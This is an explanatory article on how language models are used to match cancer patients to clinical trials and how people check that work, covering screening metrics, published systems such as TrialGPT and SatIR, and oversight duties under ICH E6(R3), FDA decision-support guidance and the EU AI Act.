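# Human oversight of language models in clinical work: trial matching and related tasks

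## How patients are matched to trials, and where people check the work

Hospitals use large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text to read and write natural language, to search patient records, draft messages and suggest answers to clinical questions. Human oversight means that people check, correct or overrule a model's output before or after it affects a patient. Matching patients to clinical trials shows in detail how this works. A trial tests a treatment on volunteers under a written plan called the protocol. The protocol's eligibility criteria consist of inclusion criteria, all of which a participant must meet, and exclusion criteria, any one of which rules a person out. Someone has to compare these criteria with medical records, and an LLM can now make the first comparison and give a person a short list, with reasons, to check.

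*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, a 2026 review, ranks recruitment as the most mature use of AI in running trials, but cautions that nobody had yet shown whether gains from a user study carry over to routine work at trial sites. Hospitals are going ahead without that evidence. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Mount Sinai in New York announced LLM matching for cancer patients across its whole health system in January 2026 and said it would publish the effect on enrolment later.

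*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 22.7% of interventional cancer trials end early and that recruitment problems are behind 34.5% of those endings, or about one cancer trial in thirteen. *National Estimates of the Participation of Patients With Cancer in Clinical Research* (2024) used accreditation data from 1,200 American cancer programmes and estimated that 7.1% of adult patients joined a treatment trial from 2013 to 2017. The rate was 21.6% at the comprehensive centres of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) and 4.1% at community programmes. With tissue banks, registries and other research included, overall participation was 21.9%. A lower figure of about 5% is still cited, for instance in *Clinical Trials Day* (2026) from the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ), which notes that it rests on older surveys.

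Reluctance explains only part of this. Healio (2024) mentions a study in which 55% of nearly 10,000 patients agreed to join a trial when offered one. Better matching cannot close the whole gap either. *Cancer Patients who Declined a Clinical Trial* cites a meta-analysis in which structural and clinical barriers accounted for more than 77% of patients who did not enrol. The structural barriers include having no suitable trial at the hospital. In the survey behind *Barriers to Clinical Trial Implementation Among Community Care Centers*, sites that do no research named limited staffing most often. An LLM can help when a suitable trial exists and the patient would qualify, but nobody has noticed. It is unclear how many patients are in that position.

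### One patient's path

Ruth, an invented patient, is 62 and has lung cancer that has grown despite a first course of treatment. A team at her hospital is recruiting for a trial of a drug that targets tumours with a particular mutation.

The team's research coordinator, who reviews records and contacts possible participants, first runs a record search, which queries the electronic health record for adults with lung cancer who came to the clinic in the past three months. The search returns 400 names. The coordinator then does prescreening, the first review of those records, before consent, tests or formal screening. The coordinator checks Ruth's visit notes, pathology report and laboratory results against one criterion at a time. An LLM can help with both steps. It can search the notes as well as the coded fields, and it can give a provisional answer on each criterion (met, not met or not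 enough information) for the coordinator to check.

If Ruth looks eligible, her oncologist has to judge whether the trial makes sense for her. Some hospitals take the question to a tumour board, a meeting of specialists who discuss individual cases. Fang and colleagues distinguish eligibility from recommendation. A doctor may advise against a trial that the patient could enter, because it is purely diagnostic, is expected to add little to standard care or conflicts with the rest of the treatment plan. Their LLM system, TrialGPT 2.0, succeeds the one in *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models*. It also helps with recommendation by ranking trials under a policy that reflects each site's priorities, but its rankings are only suggestions.

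The coordinator or the oncologist then contacts Ruth. LLMs have a smaller role at this point; Qian (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, mentions work in which LLMs wrote educational material about a specific trial. A member of the research team explains the risks to Ruth and answers her questions before she signs the consent form. The team then runs the formal screening tests that the protocol requires: new scans, blood tests and perhaps a biopsy to confirm the mutation. Finally, the investigator, the clinician responsible for the trial at that site, reviews the results and confirms that she qualifies. Fang and colleagues leave the decisions on referral, screening and enrolment to clinicians.

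The order of these steps makes it harder to catch a patient wrongly excluded than one wrongly included. If the model wrongly marks Ruth as eligible, her oncologist, the screening tests or the investigator could still catch the error, though it wastes time and may lead to a needless biopsy. But her chart is removed from the list at prescreening if the model wrongly marks her as ineligible, and nobody at a later step has a reason to open it.

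### One trial and many patients, or one patient and many trials

Ruth's case began with a trial that needed participants. Haddad, Helgeson and colleagues call this trial-centred matching in *Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence System for Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility Screening* (2021). It serves the study team, which can also use it to learn which criteria exclude the most people and whether the trial can fill its places. Patient-centred matching starts with a patient and looks for suitable trials. Ruth might ring a cancer centre to ask which trials are open to her, or her oncologist might want a ranked list during the appointment.

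A system that finds trials for a patient has to be adapted before it can find patients for a trial. The original TrialGPT took a clinician's summary of one patient and searched a public registry of trials. Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *Translating evidence into practice*, needed patients for one trial at a hospital in San Antonio, so they rebuilt TrialGPT to score the notes from each visit separately and then combine the scores for each patient. They also moved it to a model that runs inside the hospital, to protect privacy.

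Published research has focused more on finding trials for a patient than on finding patients for a trial. Of the 31 studies covered by *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (Morrison, Sushil and Young, 2025), ten dealt only with the first task, two dealt only with the second, and fourteen combined tasks. Sixteen used only synthetic data.

The amount of text to check also varies widely. In the settings that Fang and colleagues studied, telephone intake notes at the National Institutes of Health averaged 22 words, for a patient who might fit any of 1,373 trials. Consultation notes from a radiation-oncology programme in Pittsburgh averaged 987 words, for a list of 17 trials. A model given a 22-word note will presumably have to answer "not enough information" on most criteria, so a person can help by asking the patient. When the note is as long as those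 in Pittsburgh, the person's task is closer to checking the model's answers against it.

### How to score a match

Studies of matching often use three measures. As an invented example, suppose a system screens 1,000 patients for one trial, 20 of whom are truly eligible, and flags 50.

| | Truly eligible | Truly ineligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 946 | 950 |
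| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of truly eligible patients that the system finds (16 of 20, or 80%). Specificity is the share of truly ineligible patients that it correctly excludes (946 of 980, or 96.5%). Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged patients who are truly eligible (16 of 50, or 32%). Even with a specificity of 96.5%, about two of every three charts that reach the coordinator belong to ineligible patients, because ineligible patients outnumber eligible ones 49 to 1. The coordinator will see all 34 false alarms but not the four missed patients, whose charts are among the 950 that nobody plans to open.

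Researchers fill in the columns headed "truly" from a reference standard, the expert judgment against which they score a system or a reviewer. But experts can disagree. When two coordinators at the Mayo Clinic repeated the eligibility review of 38 breast cancer cases, Haddad and colleagues measured their agreement with the original reviewer at 0.60 and 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Among 201 patients whom the software processed without human help, it included seven who were ineligible according to the reference standard. A second review found that the human screeners had been wrong about five of the seven. Published accuracy figures therefore partly reflect the experts' errors.

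### What manual review costs, and whom it misses

The coordinator in San Antonio estimated about 20 minutes per chart, and longer for complex cases. At that rate, screening the 149 patients in the study by Syed and colleagues for one trial would take about 50 hours. CancerNetwork, a trade publication, gives 120 minutes per patient in oncology, where screeners have to check genomic results and the timing of earlier treatments. The two estimates probably describe different tasks, and 120 minutes is at the high end. Morrison, Sushil and Young cite a study that put the cost of eligibility screening at $129 to $336 per enrolled patient.

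Human screeners still miss eligible patients. Syed and colleagues compared their system with a human screener on 55 charts, using expert review as the reference standard. Of the 11 eligible patients, the screener found four (36.4% sensitivity) and the system found nine (81.8%). The screener wrongly flagged one ineligible patient, and the system wrongly flagged three. The result suggests, as the researchers argue, that a reviewer under time pressure turns borderline cases away. It is weak support for any broader conclusion because it comes from one trial at one site with 11 eligible patients, and the confidence intervals for sensitivity overlap (15% to 65% for the screener, 52% to 95% for the system). The researchers had also used the system's own scores to select the 55 charts.

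Doctors also vary in how well they identify eligible patients. In *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification*, physicians and ChatGPT-4.0 screened 124 tumour board registrations for breast cancer trials. Individual physicians' sensitivity varied widely, but together they found 18 of the 19 possible participants. A second reader would therefore have caught many of the patients a single physician missed, but would have doubled the time spent on screening. ChatGPT's sensitivity ranged from 0% on some trials to 100% on others, so a good result on one trial doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

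### Codes, rules and free text

The structured fields of a patient's record, such as date of birth, diagnosis codes and laboratory values, can settle some criteria without any need to read the notes. *Cohort Discovery* (Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of difficulty, from criteria that a table can answer, such as age, through medical terms that need matching by meaning, to criteria that require inference from negations or a patient's history. The diagnosis code for Ruth's cancer gives the part of the lung where it began, but not the mutation or her response to her first drug, which her doctors recorded in a pathology report and letters. Trial registries have a similar weakness. *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* (Leach, Klusty and colleagues, 2025) found that a search of ClinicalTrials.gov, the large American registry, did not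 connect "adenocarcinoma of the bronchus" with trials under "non-small cell lung cancer".

Long before LLMs, automated systems turned criteria into database queries, or used fixed rules to extract key facts from records and filtered on those facts. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2010 study of five trials in which table queries and text matching saved between 165 and 1,329 hours of review. The algorithm in *Increasing the efficiency of trial-patient matching*, built for children with cancer, cut the review workload by 85% when searching for patients and by more than 90% when searching for trials. Its precision was 12.6% for patient searches and 35.7% for trial searches. About seven of every eight patients it proposed didn't match doctors' past enrolment decisions, which the study used as its measure of correctness.

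IBM's Watson for Clinical Trial Matching was the best-known product of that period. It extracted facts from notes with older language-processing methods, and staff confirmed the facts or resolved conflicts between them. Without this staff review, its sensitivity in the Mayo Clinic test was 81.1%, its specificity 89% and its overall accuracy 87.6%. Accuracy was 90.6% in a separate group of patients whose facts staff had already checked. The test covered only a few attributes, such as tumour stage and hormone receptor status, whereas a full protocol has many more conditions. Morrison and colleagues cite an 80% rise in enrolment to breast cancer trials in a Mayo pilot of Watson, and note that systems of this type often failed to transfer to other hospitals or protocols.

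LLMs removed much of the need to write rules for each trial, but long records may exceed what a model can take in at once, and they cost money to process. Most systems therefore begin with retrieval, a search of a large collection for the passages most relevant to a question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software places the retrieved passages in the model's input and the model writes its answer from them. For a criterion such as "no radiotherapy in the past four weeks", the software would search Ruth's chart for every passage about radiotherapy and give those to the model. Morrison and colleagues warn that the method can lose the order of events, which this criterion depends on. If the search misses the only relevant letter, the model answers without it.

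Matching from free text also produces errors that a code lookup would not. The system in San Antonio, which ran on a small model from 2023, misidentified two patients with Lewy body disease as having psychosis in Alzheimer's disease. It also judged a patient eligible whom the protocol excluded for safety because of a recent cardiac episode.

### Three positions for a person

Under full approval, a person checks every suggestion before anyone acts on it. The tumour board at the University of Illinois uses a strong version of this. Clinical reviewers and TrialGPT 2.0 each list trials using the same patient information, and the board reviews both lists and chooses. Because people search too, they can catch trials the software missed. In the more usual version, the reviewer starts from the model's list and sees only the trials on it. In part of the retrospective testing by Fang and colleagues,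 clinicians assessed at most ten highly recommended trials per patient, from lists of up to 1,871.

Selective review sends only some cases to a person and lets the system decide the rest. Leach and colleagues' model sorts each patient-trial pair into one of four groups: eligible now, possibly eligible in future, not eligible, and more information needed. Reviewers then concentrate on confident matches and ambiguous cases. The workflow in *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* emails the investigator when a fact is missing or unclear, extracts the answer from the reply and classifies the patient again. Both teams tested their designs on synthetic patients. Selective review saves reviewers time, but nobody checks the cases that the system confidently but wrongly classifies as "not eligible".

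In an audit, someone draws a sample of the cases that the system has already decided and reviews them from scratch. The audit may come too late for those patients if the trial has filled up, but it is the only one of these arrangements aimed at charts that the system has discarded. It also takes a lot of work for what it finds. In the invented example above, four of the 950 unflagged charts belong to eligible patients. An auditor who reads 100 of the 950 at random, which takes about 33 hours at 20 minutes each, has about a 64% chance of finding none of the four.

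A hospital can combine these positions by requiring approval for every flagged patient and auditing the others. In a conceptual paper without new data, Qian argues that the amount of checking should be treated as a design decision, like the choice of model. Qian reasons that a system that finds more matches can still make recruitment worse if its answers are hard to verify or if reviewers trust them too much.

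## Why medicine keeps a person responsible for the decision

Rules on clinical trials, medical software and AI give people duties that a hospital cannot pass to a model, so the hospital is not entirely free to choose how much to check its matching software. Shaalan Beg of ConcertAI, a company in the field, defends a similar division of work in Targeted Oncology's *Human Oversight in the Era of AI-Enabled Trial Matching* (2026). He holds that AI cannot yet determine eligibility or manage consent on its own for most cancer studies.

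There are four main reasons to leave the decision to a person: the two kinds of error do unequal harm, the medical record omits facts, consent requires a conversation, and someone has to answer for the outcome. Some of these are much stronger arguments for having a person decide at enrolment than at prescreening.

### Unequal harms

If the model wrongly excludes Ruth, she continues with standard care and never learns that the trial was an option. Her loss depends on what else her oncologist can offer and on whether the trial drug works, which nobody knows yet. The loss is probably greatest for patients who have no other treatment. According to figures cited in a legal commentary published by Mondaq, fewer than 5% of more than 10,000 rare diseases have an approved treatment, so a trial may be a patient's only chance of treatment.

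If the model wrongly includes her, she could receive a drug that the protocol keeps from people with, for example, her heart condition. The harm can be sudden and severe, but it happens only if the coordinator, the oncologist and the investigator all miss the error. They give more protection if they judge independently. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, the system wrongly flagged 34 ineligible patients as eligible. Suppose that each of the three people lets through one ineligible patient in ten. If their errors are independent, an average of 34 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.034 ineligible patients start treatment per trial, or about one in every 29 trials. If the oncologist and the investigator simply accept the coordinator's conclusion, the average is 3.4 per trial. Reviewers do accept wrong suggestions, so the second figure is a real possibility. Not all of these patients would come to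 harm, because some criteria exist to make the results easier to interpret and have little to do with safety.

The two errors therefore call for checks in different places. Guarding against wrong inclusion requires an independent review of the few patients who are about to enrol, while guarding against wrong exclusion requires the hospital to audit discarded charts or use software that flags patients more readily.

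### Facts missing from the record

Ruth's chart may not show that another hospital gave her radiotherapy last month, or that she cannot travel to weekly appointments. The radiotherapy could make her ineligible, and the travel may lead her to decline even if she is eligible.

Ruth or her oncologist can supply these facts. A coordinator who reads only the chart cannot, because they have the same information as the model. This supports asking someone who knows the patient much more strongly than it supports adding a second reader of the same text. Software can also ask, as TrialTriage does by email, but only if it detects the gap, and a chart with an out-of-date entry looks complete.

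### Consent and the choice of treatment

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) contains the international standard for running trials, which drug regulators and industry agreed through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Under the guideline, the investigator or a delegated member of the site staff conducts the consent process and should explain what is experimental, the chance of assignment to each treatment, the risks and burdens, and the alternatives outside the trial. Ruth should have ample time to decide and satisfactory answers to her questions. The staff member who signs the form with her attests that she consented freely and apparently understood the explanation.

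The guideline allows trial teams to inform patients with videos or interactive tools, but software cannot easily replace the conversation. Ruth has to weigh extra biopsies and an uncertain benefit against a treatment whose effects her oncologist knows better, and her answer depends on what she values. An invitation can also mislead her. The commentary published by Mondaq recommends keeping human contact with possible participants because desperate patients are prone to false hope and to the therapeutic misconception, in which people mistake research for treatment designed to benefit them.

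This is probably the strongest of the four reasons, but it applies only to patients whom the team approaches. By then the software's list has already influenced which trials the oncologist mentions.

### Someone to answer for the decision

If a trial drug harms a patient who should not have received it, the patient can demand an explanation from a doctor or a hospital. A regulator can inspect the hospital, and a licensing board can stop the doctor from practising. Neither can impose a comparable sanction on a model. Doctors may also be more careful if they know they might have to explain a decision, though only if they have a fair chance of noticing the error.

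An explanation also requires records. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* points out that prescreening tools can affect who enters a trial even when the trial's protocol doesn't mention them. It says sites should keep enough documentation for an inspector to reconstruct a decision that AI influenced. In Ruth's case, that would presumably mean recording the model's version, the passages it used, its answer on each criterion and any change the coordinator made.

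### Good clinical practice

ICH E6(R3) covers drug trials that the sponsor (the organisation responsible for the trial) intends to submit to regulators. Its principles and first annex took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025. A second annex, which includes guidance on data from routine care, follows on 15 January 2027.

The investigator may delegate activities to other people or organisations but keeps the ultimate responsibility. The guideline expects the investigator to make sure that they are qualified, to keep a record of the delegation, and to oversee their work in proportion to the risk to participants and to the data. The investigator should also have enough time and enough qualified staff. A qualified physician on the investigator's team is responsible for medical decisions related to the trial. (A dentist or another qualified professional can take this role where local rules allow.)

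The duties on delegation, medical care and consent don't mention prescreening software, but other provisions apply to it. An ethics committee has to approve the recruitment procedures before the trial starts. Computerised systems used in trials should be fit for purpose, which may require the site to validate them. The investigator therefore has good reason to treat an LLM as part of the trial's conduct if a coordinator uses it to prescreen for that particular trial.

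It is less clear whether a hospital needs delegation records when it routinely searches every patient's record against all its open trials before any study team is involved. The guideline lets sites omit these records for activities that are part of ordinary clinical practice. A hospital could argue that the search is ordinary practice, but an inspector could reply that it determines who gets into the trial. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* describes how sites lack a settled way to decide how much oversight and documentation such tools need.

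A physician's signature alone does not meet this standard, which also calls for competence, time, proportionate oversight and records. The standard doesn't require a person to read every chart, and it protects trial participants far better than people the software turned away. If Ruth enrols without meeting the eligibility criteria, the investigator has to document the deviation and, if it is important, explain it and try to prevent another. But if the model wrongly excludes her, there is no deviation to document. The nearest protection is a principle that trial designers should not unnecessarily exclude particular populations.

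### The American test for decision-support software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device under American law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from that definition, and the FDA interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes the latest version, dated 29 January 2026. The FDA's recommendations are not binding, but software must meet all four criteria in the statute to be exempt.

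| What the exemption requires | How a trial-matching tool might fail |
|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | It reads a scan or a file of genetic variants instead of the written report |
| It displays or analyses medical information | It uses data with no accepted relevance to the patient's care |
| It supports a health care professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment | It advises patients directly, or a coordinator with no clinical licence, registration or certificate |
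| It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations | It ranks trials without showing the facts and criteria behind the ranking |

The fourth criterion is the closest American law comes to a rule on human oversight in this area. It concerns what the developer designed the software to do. A hospital cannot fix an opaque product by adding a checkbox for the doctor, because the doctor still could not review the recommendation independently.

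The FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, what information it needs, how they built it, and how well it performed in validation studies. For each patient, the clinician should see the relevant facts and any missing or unexpected data. The FDA also warns against information overload, so a developer should put the most relevant information first. If the software marked Ruth as ineligible because of recent radiotherapy, it could show the sentence in her chart that mentions the radiotherapy, its date and the exact wording of the criterion.

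One of the FDA's examples shows how demanding this is. A program uses a patient's record and latest mammogram report to list follow-up options, and a professional with enough time and training reviews the list. The FDA still classes the program as a device because the professional cannot tell which information the program considered, whether the developer kept the development and validation data separate, or which variables mattered most. This classification brings the program under the FDA's oversight but doesn't ban it.

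None of the dozens of examples in the guidance is about matching patients to trials. The closest may be software that takes the result of an authorised mutation test for a patient with non-small cell lung cancer and lists approved treatments. The FDA would exempt it if clinicians could review the basis for its list. A list of trials for Ruth's oncologist looks similar, but the drugs are still experimental, and the software compares her with trial protocols rather than relying on approved uses. The status of a study team's prescreening list is even less clear. Coordinators use it to decide which charts to open, so a developer could argue that the software recommends no treatment and is not a device, which would mean it doesn't need to meet the four criteria for exemption.

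A tool that helps a doctor decide within minutes whether a stroke patient should enter a trial would have trouble qualifying for the exemption. The National Law Review notes that in 2026 the FDA removed most of the wording that automatically disqualified time-critical software under the third criterion, but added time pressure to its discussion of the fourth. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time for an independent review, and it expects more automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking.

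### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on both the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that buys matching software is the deployer. The Act's human oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Oversight by a coordinator who can see that the model is wrong but may not override it would not satisfy these articles.

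Hospitals have more time than they expected to prepare for the high-risk duties in the European Union's AI Act, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards were late. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems with a use listed in the Act's Annex III now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products that EU safety law already regulates has until 2 August 2028. The amendment also softened the general duty on AI literacy, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level. Deployers of high-risk systems must still make sure that the overseers are competent.

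A prescreening tool might not be high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of high-risk uses, including scoring exams, sorting job applications and assessing credit, but not recruiting patients to trials. Matching software is more likely to qualify through medical device law, because the Act treats it as high-risk if it is a medical device and its risk class requires an outside body to assess it. Whether it is a device depends largely on the purpose the provider declares. A provider might describe the same program as a way to save coordinators time or as advice on treatment, with different legal results.

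The July amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, a part whose failure can make an otherwise regulated product high-risk. Functions that only assist users or make a service more efficient no longer count, which would help a vendor that adds prescreening to a larger product, unless the prescreening software is itself a medical device. The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A tool built for one trial might qualify, but a hospital-wide service that also guides care would have a weaker claim. These rules could change again, because the European Commission (2025) has proposed revising medical device law and the list of product laws that the AI Act relies on.

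*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act's duty to make people aware of automation bias. It argues that the duty is hard to enforce and that the Act, because it concentrates on providers, deals inadequately with design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A hospital could train every coordinator to recognise automation bias and still give them too many charts to check properly.

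### The case against required review

Suppose Ruth's hospital asks a coordinator to approve 50 suggestions in an hour. That leaves 72 seconds for each chart, when a full review takes about 20 minutes. The coordinator is unlikely to find a contradictory sentence in an old letter, but the approval carries the coordinator's name. If a patient is then harmed, the hospital and the vendor can both cite the approval in their defense. Requiring this kind of review protects the hospital and the vendor better than the patient, and it may discourage them from fixing the software.

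The rules address part of this objection. ICH E6(R3) requires investigators to have enough time and staff, and Article 26, where it applies, requires overseers to have authority. But neither sets a minimum time per chart or a maximum share of errors that a reviewer may miss. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require human involvement in automated decisions, in less specific terms than the EU. Without a measurable standard, a hospital can show that someone was present much more easily than it can show that they could have caught the error.

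These rules also do not settle who pays compensation. That depends mainly on national law on negligence and defective products, and on what each party knew and did. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treats how far the overseer followed the provider's instructions as one relevant question. Under ICH E6(R3), the consent form may not release the investigator, the hospital, the sponsor or their contractors from liability for negligence, so they cannot ask Ruth to accept the risk of their mistakes. A wrongly excluded patient is in a weaker position, because she would first have to discover the error and then probably show that she would have enrolled and done better.

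Required review also takes time. At 20 minutes each, reviewing the 50 flagged charts in the invented example would take nearly 17 hours. If the coordinator can spare ten hours a week, the last patient waits more than a week and a half, during which her cancer may progress or the trial may fill. Reading all 1,000 charts would take 333 hours, which is the workload the software was supposed to remove. The ICH guideline warns against unnecessary burdens on participants and investigators.

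A reviewer with a veto can also cause the search to miss more eligible patients. In San Antonio, sensitivity was 36.4% for the human screener and 81.8% for the system. If their errors were independent and both had to agree, they would find about 30% of eligible patients (0.364 × 0.818). If either could send a patient forward, they would find about 88%. These figures are rough, and a screener who sees the system's reasons might do better than one who works alone. Still, the calculation suggests that at prescreening a hospital gains more from letting people add patients than from letting them remove patients.

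Most of these objections are weak at enrolment. Few patients remain, a physician has to talk to each of them anyway, and an error could expose a patient to a dangerous drug. A veto makes sense at this stage if the person holding it has the time and evidence to use it.

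## Narrowing thousands of trials or patients to a short list

Software usually discards most of the possible matches before a coordinator or doctor sees any. The candidate set is the trials or patients still under consideration at a given stage. For Ruth, it might start with more than 20,000 open trials in the United States and end with the ten that her oncologist reads. An LLM could compare her with every trial, one criterion at a time, but this would take too much time and computing, so most systems first run a search that needs less of both.

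### Finding trials for one patient

Later systems are usually compared with the search stage of TrialGPT, published in 2024. *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* describes how, in this stage, an LLM reads a short summary of the patient and writes up to 32 search terms in order of importance. Ruth's list might begin with "non-small cell lung cancer", followed by her mutation and the drug that stopped working.

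The software then runs two searches for each term in parallel. BM25, a standard word-based method, favours trials that contain the term's words, especially words that are rare in the collection. MedCPT, a neural network for medical text, converts the term and each trial into lists of numbers and ranks the trials by how close their numbers are to the term's. It can therefore connect "adenocarcinoma of the bronchus" with "non-small cell lung cancer", although they share no words.

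With 32 terms and two searches, there are 64 rankings to combine. TrialGPT does this with reciprocal rank fusion, which uses only a trial's position in each ranking, because the raw scores of the two searches are on different scales:

score of a trial = sum, over both searches and all terms, of 1 / (i × (rank + 20))

Here i is the term's place in the LLM's list, and rank is the trial's position in one search for that term. Dividing by i gives the first term ten times the weight of the tenth. The constant 20 keeps a single first place from deciding the result. Suppose, for Ruth's first term, trial A comes 1st in the word-based search and 200th in the other search, while trial B comes 10th in both. Trial A scores 1/21 + 1/220 = 0.052 and trial B scores 1/30 + 1/30 = 0.067, so B ranks higher. Without the constant, A would score 1.005 and B would score 0.2.

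When GPT-4 wrote the search terms, TrialGPT narrowed the collection to 5.5% of its trials on average while keeping at least 90% of the relevant ones. For a collection of 26,000 trials, the short list would contain about 1,400. The 500 highest-ranked trials contained 86.2% of the relevant ones, compared with 50.0% when the software searched with the patient's raw note. One of the three test sets also included search terms written by clinicians, which did better than the raw notes but worse than the LLM's terms.

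Ruth's oncologist could not count on the same results, because the 183 patients in the tests were synthetic, their notes were only one or two paragraphs long, and the tests ignored where each trial was and whether it was still recruiting. The benchmarks can also overlook suitable trials. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the organisers of TREC, a series of public search competitions, had experts judge only the trials that competing teams ranked highly. In 2022 the experts judged about 700 trials per patient, from a registry of more than 375,000. If every team missed a suitable trial, nobody judged it, so a later system is not penalised for missing it too. *TrialJev* (2026) presents a newer screening model but still relies on TREC's synthetic patients and uses no hospital records.

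### Newer ways to search

*TrialMatchAI* (Abdallah, Nakken and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system built from open models that a hospital can run on its own computers. The system first removes trials that have closed or that don't fit the patient's age, sex or location. It then combines BM25 keyword search with a search by meaning, using synonyms to widen both, and passes 500 trials to a small LLM that reorders them. On the two TREC benchmarks, more than 90% of the relevant trials were in the top 3%, or about 800 trials. TrialGPT's figure was 5.5%, but the two are not directly comparable because TrialGPT's average includes a third, much smaller collection.

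Abdallah and colleagues also tested TrialMatchAI on 52 real patients with metastatic cancer at the Netherlands Cancer Institute, using a pool of 217 trials. For 48 of the patients (92.3%), the system's top 20 included a trial to which their doctors had assigned them. This result probably overstates the system's accuracy, because the researchers chose the 52 from 947 patients for having available data that overlapped well with the criteria of their assigned trials. When the work appeared in a journal in March 2026, Nakken said in Oslo University Hospital's *Publication in Nature Communications* that such systems still needed validation in larger and more diverse groups before routine use.

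A more basic objection to searching by similarity is that a trial can closely match a patient's record and still exclude her. A trial for Ruth's exact cancer may reject anyone who has had chemotherapy, as she has, yet rank high enough to push a trial she could enter off the list. In *SatIR*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) use LLMs to translate the trials' criteria and the patient's record into logical conditions with standard medical codes. An ordinary database query then finds the trials whose conditions the patient meets. For 59 synthetic patients, SatIR found 92% to 94% of the suitable trials, while TrialGPT's search found 54% to 70% with lists of the same length. The lists averaged 36 to 121 trials, depending on the search goal.

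That comparison counts only trials that at least one of the tested methods found and that GPT-5 judged suitable. Two clinicians checked 27 of GPT-5's judgments, and one accepted 25 while the other accepted 24. When measured against the official expert labels on part of the TREC 2022 benchmark, SatIR found 45% to 54% of the eligible trials and TrialGPT's search found 14% to 27%. SatIR's advantage therefore does not depend on GPT-5's judgments, but SatIR still missed about half of the eligible trials. TrialGPT did much worse here than in its own tests, partly because the lists held only 20 to 50 trials.

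Zhou and colleagues prove that their query returns every trial that satisfies the logical conditions, but the proof does not cover the translation from ordinary language. They examined 57 clear misses that TrialGPT's search had caught, and traced 27 to mistakes in translating the patient's record or the trial and another 14 to records that omitted a fact or stated it too vaguely.

TrialGPT 2.0 searches only when a hospital's list exceeds 1,500 trials. Otherwise, the LLM assesses every trial in full. Of the settings that Fang and colleagues studied, only the University of Illinois, with 1,871 trials, was above that limit. Even without a search step, a good match can rank too low for anyone to read it. In one test, clinicians wrote 126 synthetic patient descriptions, each to fit one known trial among 1,373. TrialGPT 2.0 placed the intended trial in its top ten for an average of 70% of patients,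 compared with 54% for the original TrialGPT. Because 1,373 trials is below the limit for searching, the newer system's failures came from its assessment and ranking.

### Finding patients for one trial

When Ruth's hospital looks for participants for a single trial, the software usually filters on structured data first, as it did in the record search that returned Ruth and 399 other patients. Such filters are fast and easy to inspect, but they predictably miss some patients diagnosed at another hospital, whose local records may mention the cancer in a letter but have no code for it. A safer filter removes patients only when the data contradict a criterion. It would remove a 15-year-old from an adult trial but keep a patient with no recorded kidney test, so the list would be longer.

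The next step is to retrieve passages about each criterion from the remaining patients' notes for the LLM to read. Ghosh and colleagues describe how RECTIFIER, which a later randomized trial tested in practice, did this for a heart failure trial, using three years of notes from a pool of 3,000 patients. Its answers were 92.7% accurate, compared with 89.1% for trained staff without a clinical licence. Morrison and colleagues report that retrieval and other measures also cut RECTIFIER's cost with GPT-4 from $15.88 to about two cents per patient.

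How much relevant information a passage search misses depends on the eligibility criterion. *Reasoning-Guided Retrieval Improves Oncology Trial Eligibility Matching From Clinical Notes* (Shetye, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2026) compared a single search for passages similar to the query with a method in which the LLM could search up to eight times and rewrite its query after seeing the results. Both methods could read up to 64 passages. For a complex set of criteria in stage III lung cancer, repeated searching raised recall from 69% to 84%. For looking up particular mutations, both methods were 95% to 96% accurate.

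Tempus, a company that works on trial matching, published this conference abstract, so the results need independent confirmation. The pattern is plausible, though. A single search should find Ruth's mutation, which is probably in one pathology report. Finding out whether her cancer grew during her first treatment, and when she last had radiotherapy, may require several letters that use different words. Even the better method missed about one in six eligible cases on the complex task.

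### How losses multiply

Suppose that a structured filter keeps 95% of eligible patients, passage retrieval keeps 92% of those, and the LLM's final judgment keeps 90% of those remaining. Of 1,000 eligible patients, 950 pass the filter, 874 remain after retrieval, and 787 reach the short list. Although each stage keeps at least 90% of the eligible patients it receives, overall sensitivity is only about 79%, and roughly one eligible patient in five is dropped before a person reviews anything. Improving the last stage to 95% would raise overall sensitivity only to 83%, because that stage cannot recover patients dropped by the first two.

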